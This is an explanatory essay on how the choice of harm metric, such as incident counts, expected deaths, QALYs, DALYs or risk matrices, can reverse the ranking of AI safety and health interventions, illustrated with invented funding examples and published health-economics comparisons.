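# Does the choice of harm metric change which AI safety interventions come first?

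## What is a harm metric, and what choices does it contain?

A harm metric is a rule that turns the effects of an event or policy into one number or rank, so that people can compare harms. Examples include counting deaths, adding up damage in dollars, and asking experts to rate severity from one to five. Health services and transport ministries have long used such rules to decide which treatments to buy and which roads to make safer. People who fund or regulate AI safety need them too, because the harms they want to prevent differ so much. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, places existential risks, from which humanity could never recover its full potential, on the same scale as the more than 1,000 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of events in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm.

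People who agree on the facts can still fund different programmes if they use different harm metrics. For example, a funder might be able to pay for only one of two programmes (the numbers are invented). The first improves the testing of AI products already in use and would prevent 2,000 incidents, mostly fraud, harassment and wrongly refused benefits, but including three deaths. The second lowers the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic by one in a million, and the pandemic would kill 100 million people. An incident count is the number of recorded harmful events, each counted once whatever its size. On that metric the first programme is better, because it prevents 2,000 incidents while the second prevents an expected one-millionth of an incident. Expected deaths are the number of deaths in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability, then summed. On that metric the second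 programme is better, because it prevents 100 expected deaths while the first prevents three.

A harm metric turns a description of the world into a number. This requires deciding what counts as harm, whose harm matters, how bad each kind is, how much a harm next century counts today, how to treat small probabilities and how to combine harms to different people. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observe that the ethical viewpoint behind a criterion for acceptable risk can strongly affect which risks meet it, and that organisations rarely make that viewpoint explicit.

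### What goes into the count, and whose harm it is

Even an incident count needs a definition of an incident. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risk by severity, defines one as any event or chain of events in which the development, deployment or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, use a stricter causal test and count only harm that would not have occurred without the AI's behaviour. They also separate tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, from intangible harm, such as psychological distress, and harm that definitely happened from harm that plausibly could have. An analyst who includes indirect causes, distress and near-misses will count many more incidents than one who excludes all three. Two of the main public repositories have substantially different totals, and Hoffmann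 and Frase think this is probably because they define incidents and collect data differently.

The same difficulty arises in law. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but there is no agreed unit for the harms it covers. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that these are harms to health, safety and fundamental rights, and that the Act also mentions democracy, the rule of law and the environment.

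A harm metric also compares an outcome with a default, which the analyst chooses. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure harm roughly as how far a person's utility falls below a default utility. In one of their examples, a patient can stay on a medication worth 0.5, on a scale where 1 is a complete cure, or have surgery that cures completely but kills with a small probability *p*. If the default is full health, the medication does 0.5 of harm and the surgery does *p* in expectation, so surgery is less harmful. If the patient is used to life on the medication and the default is 0.5, the medication does no harm and the surgery does 0.5*p* in expectation.

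The choice of whose harm counts, and whether everyone's counts equally, is easiest to see where regulators put a monetary value on preventing deaths. The value of a statistical life is the amount people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own risk by one in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to avoid one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes, sets the value at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

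American agencies normally apply the same value of life to all ages. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that doubled this value for people under 18 in sensitivity analyses, which test how much a result depends on its assumptions. The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026. In its Federal Register notice (2026), it objected that the evidence came from a handful of surveys and that the value of a life would halve on a person's eighteenth birthday. It also recalled the outcry in 2003 over a "senior discount" that the Environmental Protection Agency had applied to deaths over the age of 65. Counting life-years, the years of life that a death takes away, also gives an old person's death less weight because fewer years remain, but it usually causes no outcry.

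An equity weight is a factor used to deliberately count a benefit for more when it goes to someone worse off. The Green Book, the UK government's manual for appraising policies, derives such weights from a parameter for aversion to inequality. The usual formula divides a typical income by the recipient's income and raises the result to the power of that parameter. At the current value of 1.3, a pound for a household on half the typical income counts as much as about £2.46 for a household on the typical income. Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend 1.25 in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report that the Treasury commissioned, which would lower the weight to 2.38.

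### How bad is it? One death and one long illness

Health economists have done the most work on severity, and they use two standard units. The QALY, or quality-adjusted life-year, weights a year of life by health, from 0 for death to 1 for full health. The DALY, or disability-adjusted life-year, is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. A good policy therefore adds QALYs and averts DALYs. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, trace this difference to the units' original purposes. Researchers devised the QALY to judge the quality of health care and the DALY to measure the total burden of disease worldwide.

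The weights also have different origins. QALY weights come from preferences. In one method, the time trade-off, people say how many healthy years would be as good as a longer period in a worse state. Someone who finds six healthy years as good as ten with an illness gives that illness a weight of 0.6. More often, patients fill in a standard questionnaire about pain, mobility and other aspects of health, and analysts convert the answers into weights using values collected from the general public. DALY weights use the opposite scale, from 0 for perfect health to 1 for a state as bad as being dead. Since 2010 they have come mainly from surveys in which members of the public read descriptions of two hypothetical people and choose the healthier one.

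DALY weights measure only loss of health. Turner and colleagues report the criticism that this undervalues blindness, since a blind person need not be in poor health, even if blindness changes their life a great deal. QALY weights have a different weakness because they can depend on who is asked. People who become paraplegic tend to adapt over time more than outsiders expect, so patients and the public can value the same condition differently.

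A small calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. An AI failure kills one 50-year-old and leaves another with a lifelong illness that doesn't shorten her life. Both would otherwise have lived 30 more years in the average health of their age group, which has a quality weight of 0.9. (Real average health is well below 1. An English study put men's life expectancy at birth at 79.7 years, or 68.2 after weighting for quality.) The illness lowers the survivor's quality weight to 0.6, and its disability weight is 0.2.

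The death is a loss of 30 × 0.9 = 27 QALYs, and the illness is a loss of 30 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 9. DALYs are the sum of years of life lost and years lived with disability. To calculate years of life lost, global studies use a reference table built from the longest remaining life expectancy recorded in any country at each age. If the table gives 40 years at age 50, the death counts as 40 DALYs and the illness as 30 × 0.2 = 6.

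| Metric | The death | The illness | Illnesses that equal one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident count | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deaths | 1 | 0 | no number is enough |
| Life-years lost | 30 | 0 | no number is enough |
| QALYs lost | 27 | 9 | 3 |
| DALYs | 40 | 6 | about 7 |

The last column shows the exchange rate that each metric contains. This rate depends on technical details that few readers of a final figure would notice. For instance, many economic evaluations use local life expectancy instead of the reference table, which would cut the DALYs for the death to 30 and the exchange rate to five. Analysts also can't safely convert a QALY weight into a disability weight by subtracting it from one. Here that would have produced a disability weight of 0.4, twice the figure assumed. A Belgian study that Turner and colleagues cite found that the relationship between the two kinds of weight is monotonic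 but not linear.

The WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life-year, weights a year of life by reported or estimated wellbeing, so it can count harms other than poor health. In the British version, which the OECD describes in *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom*, one WELLBY is a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. If the illness above lowers the victim's life satisfaction by two points for 30 years, the loss is 60 WELLBYs. The UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* gives a central value of £13,000 per WELLBY, which makes the loss £780,000. The death is harder to measure, because the analyst must first decide where to place being dead on the satisfaction scale.

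AI researchers have started to build their own exchange rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) sets out six levels of severity, starting from numbers of deaths and translating those into equivalent amounts of dollar damage and job losses. These equivalences are open to dispute, but they are explicit. Much AI harm data can't support such equivalences because, according to Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, it is typically ordinal, meaning that it ranks harms by severity without measuring how much worse one is than the next. Adding or averaging such ratings accidentally introduces an exchange rate, because it treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that people's appetite for risk may differ significantly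 if they measure impact by quality of life instead of lives lost.

### Time, chance and addition

Discounting converts future costs and benefits to a present value. At a yearly rate *r*, a benefit *t* years away counts for 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* of its size. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) sets a standard rate of 3.5%, made up of 0.5% for impatience, 1% for the risk of unforeseen catastrophe and 2% because people in future will probably be richer and so gain less from an extra pound. For effects on life and health, the guidance drops the 2%, leaving a rate of 1.5%, on the grounds that an extra year of life does not lose value as incomes rise.

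Both rates decline for effects more than 30 years away, but the gap between their results still grows. A hundred deaths prevented 60 years from now count as about 44 today at the health rate and 15 at the standard one. Freeman and Groom want to abolish the separate health rate and use 3% for nearly everything, though they would let the money value of health grow over time, which could largely cancel the change. They make an exception, at 1.5%, for projects that help most when society is doing worst, such as pandemic preparedness. The same reasoning seems to cover work against AI catastrophes. For effects more than 125 years away, they recommend an explicit analysis of welfare instead of a fixed rate.

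Discounting practice in global health is also unsettled. The Global Burden of Disease study, the main source of DALY figures, stopped discounting them in its 2010 edition. But *A Systematic Review of Cost-Effectiveness Studies Reporting Cost-per-DALY Averted* (Neumann, Thorat and colleagues, 2016) covers 479 studies from 2000 to 2015, of which 73% discounted at 3%, and 28% also gave years of life different weights at different ages.

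Expected deaths treat a certain loss of one life and a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million lives as equal. Standard QALYs likewise treat a sure extra year as equal to a coin flip between two years and none. Studies that ask people to choose between certain and uncertain lengths of life consistently find that people don't value them this way. Beckers and colleagues discuss a fix called probability weighting, which replaces each probability with the weight people seem to give it. Drivers, for example, treat the one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash as zero. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans gave the risk of another attack too much weight and drove instead of flying, and more people died as a result. A funder who rounds one in a million down to zero would count no expected lives saved by the pandemic programme, while one who inflates it would count more than 100.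 The American example suggests caution, since a weighting that accurately describes how people choose can still lead to bad decisions.

Another choice is whether to add up harms across people. If a headache does any harm, some number of headaches must add up to more than one death, a conclusion many people reject. A plain sum also doesn't reflect who is harmed. One unit of harm to each of 1,000 people gives the same total whether the victims were picked by chance or all belong to one poor minority. Beckers and colleagues propose listing in advance the groups that a policy must not single out, and adding a penalty whenever the average harm within such a group exceeds the average for everyone by a set margin. Someone still has to choose the groups and the size of the penalty.

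### Harm prevented per dollar

A harm metric measures how much harm an option prevents. Cost-effectiveness divides that amount by the cost. Health economists usually report the inverse, as cost per DALY averted or per QALY gained, and divide the extra cost of an option over an alternative by its extra effect. Suppose one programme averts 1,000 DALYs for $10 million and another averts 300 for $1 million, both compared with doing nothing. The first prevents more harm, but the second costs about $3,300 per DALY averted, a third of the first programme's $10,000. Ranking risks by size therefore does not rank the interventions that address them.

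A shared unit does make such comparisons possible across very different threats. Koessler and colleagues see this as one advantage of stating AI risks in expected fatalities or dollars, because a company could then hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard and spend its safety budget consistently.

### Disagreement about values and disagreement about facts

Suppose a colleague tells the funder that the pandemic programme would lower the probability of disaster by one in 100 million, not one in a million. The expected deaths it averts fall from 100 to one, so the testing programme, which averts three, comes out ahead. The colleague and the funder are using the same metric and disagree only about a fact, which evidence could in principle settle. A second colleague accepts the one-in-a-million estimate but thinks that 2,000 people who really will be cheated or harassed have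 a stronger claim than 100 statistical lives. Better forecasting will not change her mind, because she disagrees about which harms should count for more.

People disagree about the facts of AI enough that their disagreement can be mistaken for one about values. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5, to AI capabilities that could cause mass harm and to competitive racing between developers. Their average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030, under business as usual, was 21.5% for the capabilities and 16.6% for racing. The 95% intervals overlap (16.9% to 26.4% and 12.0% to 21.6%), but they describe only the uncertainty of the average, and individual experts can differ much more. Koessler and colleagues consider AI risk estimates so unreliable that they should inform decisions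 without determining them. They also name three questions that would remain even with good estimates: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much weight to give the cost of safety measures, and how to act under uncertainty about these matters.

Both kinds of disagreement often affect a single number. The Treasury's 3.5% discount rate includes a forecast of economic growth, which Freeman and Groom would lower from 2% to 1.5% based on recent evidence. It also includes the 0.5% for impatience, which would be zero under some views of welfare, with questions of fairness left for a separate discussion. Analysts who use different discount rates may disagree about the economy, about what people today owe future generations, or about both, and they have to compare the components of their rates to find out.

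## When can a change of metric reverse a ranking?

A rank reversal occurs when changing only the harm metric changes which of two options comes first. This can happen only if each option is better than the other at preventing some kind of harm, so people who weigh harms differently can still agree on what to fund.

### Weights, dominance and switching values

Suppose an analyst lists how much of each kind of harm an option prevents per dollar. With three kinds of harm, option A is described by the vector a = (a₁, a₂, a₃) and option B by b = (b₁, b₂, b₃). Many harm metrics amount to a third vector, w = (w₁, w₂, w₃), which gives the weight of one unit of each harm. The score of A is w·a = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃, and A ranks above B when w·(a − b) is positive. An incident count gives incidents a weight of one and everything else zero. Equity weights fit this model if the vectors have separate entries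 for harm to poorer and richer people. A penalty for harm concentrated in one group does not fit, because it depends on how the harm is spread as well as on the total.

A dominates B if it prevents at least as much of every kind of harm and more of at least one. Every entry in a − b is then zero or positive, so the weighted total is positive for any positive weights, and A always ranks above B. If neither option dominates, each prevents more of some kind of harm, and an analyst can put either one first by giving nearly all the weight to a harm it prevents more of.

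Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, prove this result for weighted averages and measure how often dominance occurs in real rankings. The Human Development Index weights health, education and income equally. In the 2004 data for 177 countries, one country dominated the other in just under 70% of the 15,576 pairs, so no reweighting could reverse their order. For the Environmental Performance Index, the share was 47% when the data were grouped into two broad variables and only 1.5% when the same data were grouped into ten. The share fell because finer categories reveal disagreements that broad averages hide. Adding variables does not lower the share by itself, since duplicating a variable and splitting its weight between the copies changes nothing. An analyst who merges all AI harms into two broad kinds would therefore probably find more stable rankings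 than one who lists ten, partly because merging already fixes some of the weights.

The size of a lead is a poor guide to whether it will survive a change of weights. In the same development data, Australia led Sweden and Ireland led Canada by the same margin, 0.006. Australia was ahead of Sweden on all three components, so no change of weights would reverse their order. Ireland was behind Canada on health, and moving five percentage points of weight to health from each of the other two components would put Canada ahead.

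Suppose intervention A prevents *g* more units of one harm than B does, and B prevents *h* more units of a second harm than A does. If each unit of these harms has weight w₁ and w₂ respectively, A leads by w₁g − w₂h, so it comes first as long as w₂/w₁ is below g/h. The ratio g/h is the switching value, the relative weight at which the interventions tie and beyond which their order changes. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the current edition of the UK appraisal manual, uses the term for any key variable and requires analysts to calculate switching values for their preferred option. For benefits that can't be priced, it suggests working out what the benefit would have to be worth to justify the project, then explaining whether that value is likely. People who can't agree on an exact weight may still agree on whether it is above or below the switching value.

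### Four invented mitigations

The figures in this table are invented. Each row shows the harm that a programme would prevent for $10 million.

| Programme | Incidents | Expected deaths | Healthy life-years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter against AI-assisted fraud | 20,000 | 1 | 440 |
| Chatbot safeguards for users in crisis | 2,000 | 20 | 1,200 |
| Limits on compulsive use of AI companions | 50 | 2 | 5,100 |
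| Safeguards against AI help with making pathogens | almost 0 | 100 | 3,000 |

The life-year metric counts both early death and illness. The pathogen safeguards prevent 100 deaths, each of which would have cost 30 healthy years. The companion limits prevent few deaths, but they might save 50,000 people a tenth of a healthy year each, and hardly any of those people would have appeared in an incident database.

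The fraud filter ranks first by incidents, the pathogen safeguards by deaths, and the companion limits by life-years. Changing the metric from incidents to either deaths or life-years reverses five of the six pairs. Changing it from deaths to life-years reverses only two, both involving the companion limits.

Some of these reversals require much more unusual values than others. The fraud filter prevents 20,000 more incidents than the pathogen safeguards but 99 fewer deaths. If only incidents and deaths count, the two programmes tie when one death is as bad as about 202 incidents (20,000/99). Many people would consider a death worse than 202 typical frauds, and they would all put the pathogen safeguards first even if they disagreed about how much worse.

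The companion limits and the pathogen safeguards are harder to rank. The companion limits lead by 2,100 healthy life-years. The life-year totals already include the years lost to death, but a funder might want to add something for each death, perhaps for the grief of relatives. The pathogen safeguards prevent 98 more deaths, so they move ahead if the addition exceeds 2,100/98, or about 21 healthy life-years per death, and reasonable people could choose a number above or below that.

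The crisis safeguards never come first under any set of weights, but comparing programmes only in pairs wouldn't show this, because no other programme dominates them. They rank second on incidents and deaths and third on life-years. If the fraud filter and the pathogen safeguards scale down in proportion, a funder could do better by spending $1 million on the filter and $9 million on the pathogen safeguards. This would prevent the same 2,000 incidents, about 90 deaths instead of 20, and the loss of about 2,740 life-years instead of 1,200. A mixture can't score higher than both of its parts, so at least one of those two programmes always beats the crisis safeguards.

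### How often would a random pair reverse?

A funder with a hundred options can't examine all 4,950 pairs, but a simple model can roughly estimate how many would reverse. The model uses the logarithm of cost-effectiveness because options can differ by factors of ten or more. Let σ be the standard deviation of these logarithms across options under the first metric. To convert to a second metric, the analyst multiplies each option's score by a factor, such as the number of healthy life-years lost per death, which adds the logarithm of that factor to the option's log score.

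Reversals can happen only because the factor varies between options, since a uniform factor would shift all the log scores equally. For example, a death in a pandemic might mean the loss of 30 healthy years, and a teenager's suicide 60. Let τ be the spread of the log factor across options, and assume that the log factor is normally distributed, as the original log scores are, and independent of them.

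Now take two options at random. The gap between them under the first metric has a spread of σ√2, and the conversion adds a second gap with a spread of τ√2. The order reverses when the second gap points the other way and is larger. Divide each gap by its own spread and plot the pair as a point, with the first gap on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical. Independent normal variables of equal spread have no preferred direction, so the point is equally likely to lie at any angle from the centre. The angles that produce a reversal form two opposite wedges, each of size arctan(τ/σ), out of a full circle of 2π. Therefore:

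probability of reversal = arctan(τ/σ) / π

The table's middle column assumes that σ is a factor of ten, so about two-thirds of options are within a factor of ten of the typical one.

| τ/σ | Typical variation in the conversion factor | Pairs that reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.4 times | 5% |
| 0.5 | 3 times | 15% |
| 1 | 10 times | 25% |
| 3 | 1,000 times | 40% |

Most reversals involve options that were close under the first metric. If σ and τ are both a factor of ten, a pair of options with a tenfold gap reverses 24% of the time, and a pair with a thousandfold gap only 2%. The ratio should be low for metrics that measure similar things, such as QALYs and DALYs, for which health economists have counted actual reversals. It could be far higher for incidents and expected deaths.

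The formula is a special case of Greiner's relation, a 1909 result that *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) states for two normally distributed variables. Kendall's tau (unrelated to the τ above) is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Under Greiner's relation, Kendall's tau equals (2/π) arcsin ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores, so the share of pairs that reverse is arccos(ρ)/π. *Dependence in elliptical partial correlation graphs* (2020) also gives this relation for the wider elliptical family, which includes distributions with more extreme values.

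The independence assumption matters more, because it keeps ρ positive and the expected share of reversals at or below a half. In the invented table, five of the six pairs reversed between incidents and deaths, because the programmes that prevent many incidents prevent few deaths per incident (the conversion factor). Real AI harms may often have this pattern. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect frequency and severity to be negatively correlated in many, if not most, fields that manage risk, because past safety work has made the worst events rarer. If the two metrics' scores are also negatively correlated, more than half of the pairs reverse.

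The model also fails for options that score zero, because zero has no logarithm, and for options that fall into separate clusters, such as consumer protection and pandemic prevention. Studying a random pair isn't always right either, because a funder who can afford only one programme cares about the winner, and any rival might overtake it. With three options and only a little variation in the conversion factor, the winner changes about one and a half times as often as a random pair reverses. The model also assumes that every score is known. If an analyst estimates τ from published figures, the estimate will include the errors in those figures, and the analyst will attribute to the choice of metric some reversals that better evidence would remove.

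### Does the order matter to the decision?

A change in ranking doesn't always change which programmes a funder pays for. Suppose an agency funds every programme that prevents a death for less than $14.2 million, the American transport department's value of a statistical life. All four invented programmes pass, since the most expensive, the fraud filter, costs $10 million per death prevented. All four would also pass a limit of $50,000 per healthy life-year, because the filter is again the most expensive, at about $22,700. The two metrics rank two pairs of programmes in opposite orders, but the agency funds all four either way. If it lowered the life-year limit to $5,000, the fraud filter and the crisis safeguards would fail.

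A new metric can also change which programmes pass a threshold without changing their order. If it includes indirect harms and raises every score by half, some programmes may now pass. *The Green Book 2026* advises analysts not to reject a proposal only because its benefit-cost ratio is below a fixed threshold, since the ratio omits benefits that nobody has priced. It also limits such summary figures to comparing options with the same objective, which would rule out comparing a fraud filter with pathogen safeguards. That limit is reasonable for a department choosing between road designs, but a funder with one budget for AI safety has to compare different objectives somehow, even if only by intuition.

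Many AI developers use pass/fail rules that require extra safeguards once a model reaches a specified level of dangerous capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one such framework 0% on quantifying its risk tolerance, because it tied these levels to "severe harm" without defining severity or giving probabilities. Outsiders can't calculate a switching value for a rule like that. Two people could accept the rule but disagree about whether a system likely to cause widespread psychological distress, but no deaths, has reached the specified level.

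How an analyst summarises costs and benefits can also reverse a ranking. Suppose programme A costs $10 million, prevents $20 million of harm and causes $5 million of harm by blocking legitimate research. Programme B costs $10 million, prevents $14 million of harm and has no side effects. If the analyst subtracts A's side effect from its benefits, A has a benefit-cost ratio of 1.5 and ranks above B, at 1.4. If she adds it to the costs, A's ratio falls to 1.33 and B ranks first. By net benefit, A ranks first either way, with $5 million to B's $4 million. *The Green Book 2026* describes the same ambiguity for projects that increase or reduce carbon emissions.

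A funder who can divide the money does best to give it all to the top programme, and to move it all when a switching value is crossed, only if every extra dollar does as much good as the last. Usually the first dollars do the most good. Suppose that each doubling of a programme's budget adds the same benefit, in proportion to the programme's score in the invented table. The best split is then proportional to the scores. If the money is divided between the pathogen safeguards and the companion limits, the pathogen share is 37% when the metric is life-years, 50% at the switching value of about 21 extra life-years per death, 57% at 40, and 98% when only deaths count. Under this assumption, the budget shifts gradually through the reversal, and much larger changes come after it, while the order stays the same.

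### How a risk matrix can reverse a ranking by itself

Rankings can also change when everyone agrees about values and facts. A risk matrix is a table that assigns a priority, such as low, medium or high, to each combination of likelihood and severity categories. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists risk matrices among the common techniques for combining qualitative ratings, and the Australian government includes one in *Risk assessment for use of AI*, its guidance for public agencies. In the Australian matrix, a risk with a "rare" likelihood can't be rated above medium, however bad its consequences.

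Cox (2008) analysed risk matrices mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and it can rate the smaller of two risks higher. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats one of Cox's examples, which uses an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency category, but the first is rated medium because each spill is negligible in severity, while the second is rated high. The small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

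Risk matrices do worst when frequent harms are mild and severe harms are rare. Vatanpour and colleagues illustrate Cox's argument with a four-cell matrix, which rates a hazard as low risk if its frequency and severity are both low, and as medium risk if only one of them is high. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and the categories divide at 0.5. A hazard with frequency 0.35 and severity 0.4 has an expected harm of 0.14 and is rated low. One with frequency 0.05 and severity 0.7 has an expected harm of 0.035, a quarter as much, but is rated medium. If frequency and severity always add up to 0.75, as they do here, nearly every medium risk is smaller than every low one. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, because choosing at random would produce better decisions.

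Many organisations replace the words with numbers and multiply them, but the results then depend on whether high or low numbers mean worse. Suppose risk A has likelihood 5 and severity 2, and risk B has likelihood 3 and severity 4, on five-point scales where 5 is worst. A scores 10 and B scores 12, so B ranks first. If 1 is worst instead, A scores 1 × 4 = 4 and B scores 3 × 2 = 6, so A ranks first because lower scores are now worse. Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel examined 30 papers from the oil and gas industry and found that five numbered their scales downwards and the rest upwards. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of their work in an industry magazine, adds that small changes in the category boundaries can also change the order. One typical matrix put all losses above $20 million in its top category, so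 it would treat a loss just over that amount like one of $50 billion. Similarly, an AI matrix whose top category begins at, say, 1,000 deaths would give a serious industrial accident and human extinction the same severity rating.

*AI Harmonics* defends ordinal categories on the grounds that people with different perspectives have to rate AI harms, and that the distance between psychological, financial and physical harm may have no meaningful size. An exact number could give a false impression of knowledge. Ranking errors may also be less common in practice than in theory. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a risk matrix on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data in which frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). The matrix's low category covered a thousandfold range of risk, but they found a reversal only after adding hypothetical infections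 based on a curve fitted to the data. They conclude that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them.

Better scales help to some extent. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* uses likelihood levels that each cover a tenfold range, which separates a one-in-a-million event from a one-in-a-thousand event. The Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?* describes a redesigned matrix, used in the UK's 2020 National Risk Register, with cells that grow as the risk increases. In a study, people using it answered only 11 of 18 comparison questions correctly.

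Ordinal scales can show that one risk is larger than another when the first dominates the second, meaning it is in a higher category for both likelihood and severity. Foster and colleagues show that dominance survives any renumbering of the categories that keeps each scale in order. If one risk is more likely and the other more severe, the ratings don't determine which is larger, and an analyst needs at least rough estimates of how much more likely and how much more severe.

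## Do different counts of health loss lead to different decisions?

Health economists have often measured the same programmes with more than one metric, so we can count actual rank reversals instead of modelling them. Some of the counts below come from published studies, and we calculated the others from the figures in those studies.

### QALYs or DALYs

Few studies report both QALYs and DALYs. *Comparing the cost-per-QALYs gained and cost-per-DALYs averted literatures* (Neumann, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) counted 6,438 studies through 2016 that reported a cost per QALY and 543 that reported a cost per DALY. The QALY studies nearly all covered richer countries, while the DALY studies covered poorer ones much more often. One likely reason is that ready-made disability weights are free, while local QALY weights are expensive to collect.

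*Using QALYs versus DALYs to measure cost-effectiveness* (2020) searched for studies that reported both measures and found 11. Four concluded that the intervention saved money, which makes a cost-effectiveness ratio unnecessary. The other seven contained 11 pairs of ratios. The cost per DALY averted was higher than the cost per QALY gained in six pairs and lower in five, and the gap ranged from 6% to about 120%. Both ratios still led to the same verdict against the usual cost limits in 10 of the 11 pairs. The exception was a programme in Malawi to screen for and treat diabetic eye disease, where the two ratios fell on opposite sides of the original study's limit of $679 per unit of health. At a limit of $333, Malawi's GDP per person, the programme would have failed on both metrics.

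Most of these programmes were so far from the limit that even a large gap did not change the decision. In Uganda, repairing hernias with low-cost mesh cost more than twice as much per DALY as per QALY, but the difference was only $9. The weights probably explain most of the gaps, because many studies combined global disability weights with QALY weights from another country. An Australian study of treatment for post-traumatic stress used Australian weights for both, and its costs per DALY and per QALY differed by only about 10%.

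This evidence is encouraging but thin. Eleven pairs is a small sample, and researchers may be less likely to publish two results that conflict. The comparison also tested whether programmes passed a limit, not how they ranked.

*Measuring the Benefits of Healthcare* (Augustovski, Colantonio and colleagues, 2017) provides enough detail to check some rankings. The researchers used existing models of two vaccines, one against the human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer, and one against pneumococcal disease, to calculate DALYs avoided and QALYs gained in Argentina, Chile and the UK. GlaxoSmithKline, which makes both vaccines, funded the study. The two units differed most for HPV when the researchers discounted at 3.5% and weighted years by age in the DALYs. The DALYs avoided were then 75% of the QALYs gained in Argentina, 68% in Chile and 43% in the UK. Most analysts have since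 abandoned age weights, and the table shows the results without them.

| Benefit per 100,000 people, discounted at 3.5% | QALYs gained | DALYs avoided |
|---|---|---|
| HPV vaccine, Argentina | 2,458 | 2,211 |
| HPV vaccine, UK | 1,859 | 1,026 |
| HPV vaccine, Chile | 1,669 | 1,357 |
| Pneumococcal vaccine, Chile | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| Pneumococcal vaccine, UK | 13.2 | 17.4 |
| Pneumococcal vaccine, Argentina | 7.0 | 6.9 |

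Suppose a donor could pay for one of these vaccines in only one country, at the same cost per person everywhere. Switching from QALYs to DALYs would reverse the order of the UK and Chile for both vaccines, in opposite directions, while the other four pairs of countries would keep their order. Two reversals in six comparisons is a lot for such similar metrics, but the UK and Chile were within 20% of each other in QALYs. The number of DALYs per QALY in the table typically varies by a factor of only about 1.3. Among programmes whose cost-effectiveness differs by factors of ten, the reversal formula from the previous section predicts that this much variation would change the order of about 4% of random pairs.

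The choice of unit can still affect a decision about a single programme. Augustovski and colleagues applied a rule, once common in global health, that a programme is acceptable if it costs up to three times GDP per person for each unit of health gained. By that rule, HPV vaccination in the UK would be worth up to $2,036 per girl if health is measured in QALYs, but up to $1,124 if it is measured in DALYs. Other technical choices mattered at least as much. Without discounting, the QALYs gained from the vaccine were five to six times higher, because most of the cancers it prevents would appear decades later.

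### A hidden age weight

QALYs and DALYs would still differ if everyone agreed on how bad each illness is, because of the life-expectancy tables they use. Airoldi (2007) isolates this difference in *Gains in QALYs vs DALYs averted* by assuming identical weights and discounting.

In her example, a woman will die at 35 unless she receives a treatment that gives her 30 more years at a quality weight of 0.5. The treatment gains 30 × 0.5 = 15 QALYs. The DALY calculation uses English life tables, in which people who reach 35 live to 80 on average, and people who reach 65 live to 83. Without treatment, the woman loses 80 − 35 = 45 years. With treatment, she loses the equivalent of 15 years to disability and another 18 years by dying at 65, a total of 33. The treatment therefore averts 45 − 33 = 12 DALYs, three fewer than the QALYs it gains. The difference arises because surviving to 65 raises the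 age she could expect to reach from 80 to 83, and the DALY calculation counts those three years as an extra loss.

More generally, let L(x) be the remaining life expectancy at age x. If a treatment prevents a death at age x and adds k years of life with quality q, then:

QALYs gained = kq

DALYs averted = kq − [k + L(x + k) − L(x)]

The term in brackets would be zero if everyone could expect to reach the same age. In actual life tables it is positive and grows with the patient's age. Without discounting, an extra year in full health counts as 0.96 DALYs at age 30, 0.74 at 65 and 0.25 at 90.

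This can produce strange decisions. Airoldi imagines two dying men, aged 45 and 65, who could each live one more year at a quality weight of 0.1. Treating either man gains 0.1 QALYs. Treating the younger man averts 0.02 DALYs, but treating the older man adds 0.16. A planner minimising DALYs would refuse to treat the older man even if the treatment were free, although the calculation assumes that his extra year is better than death.

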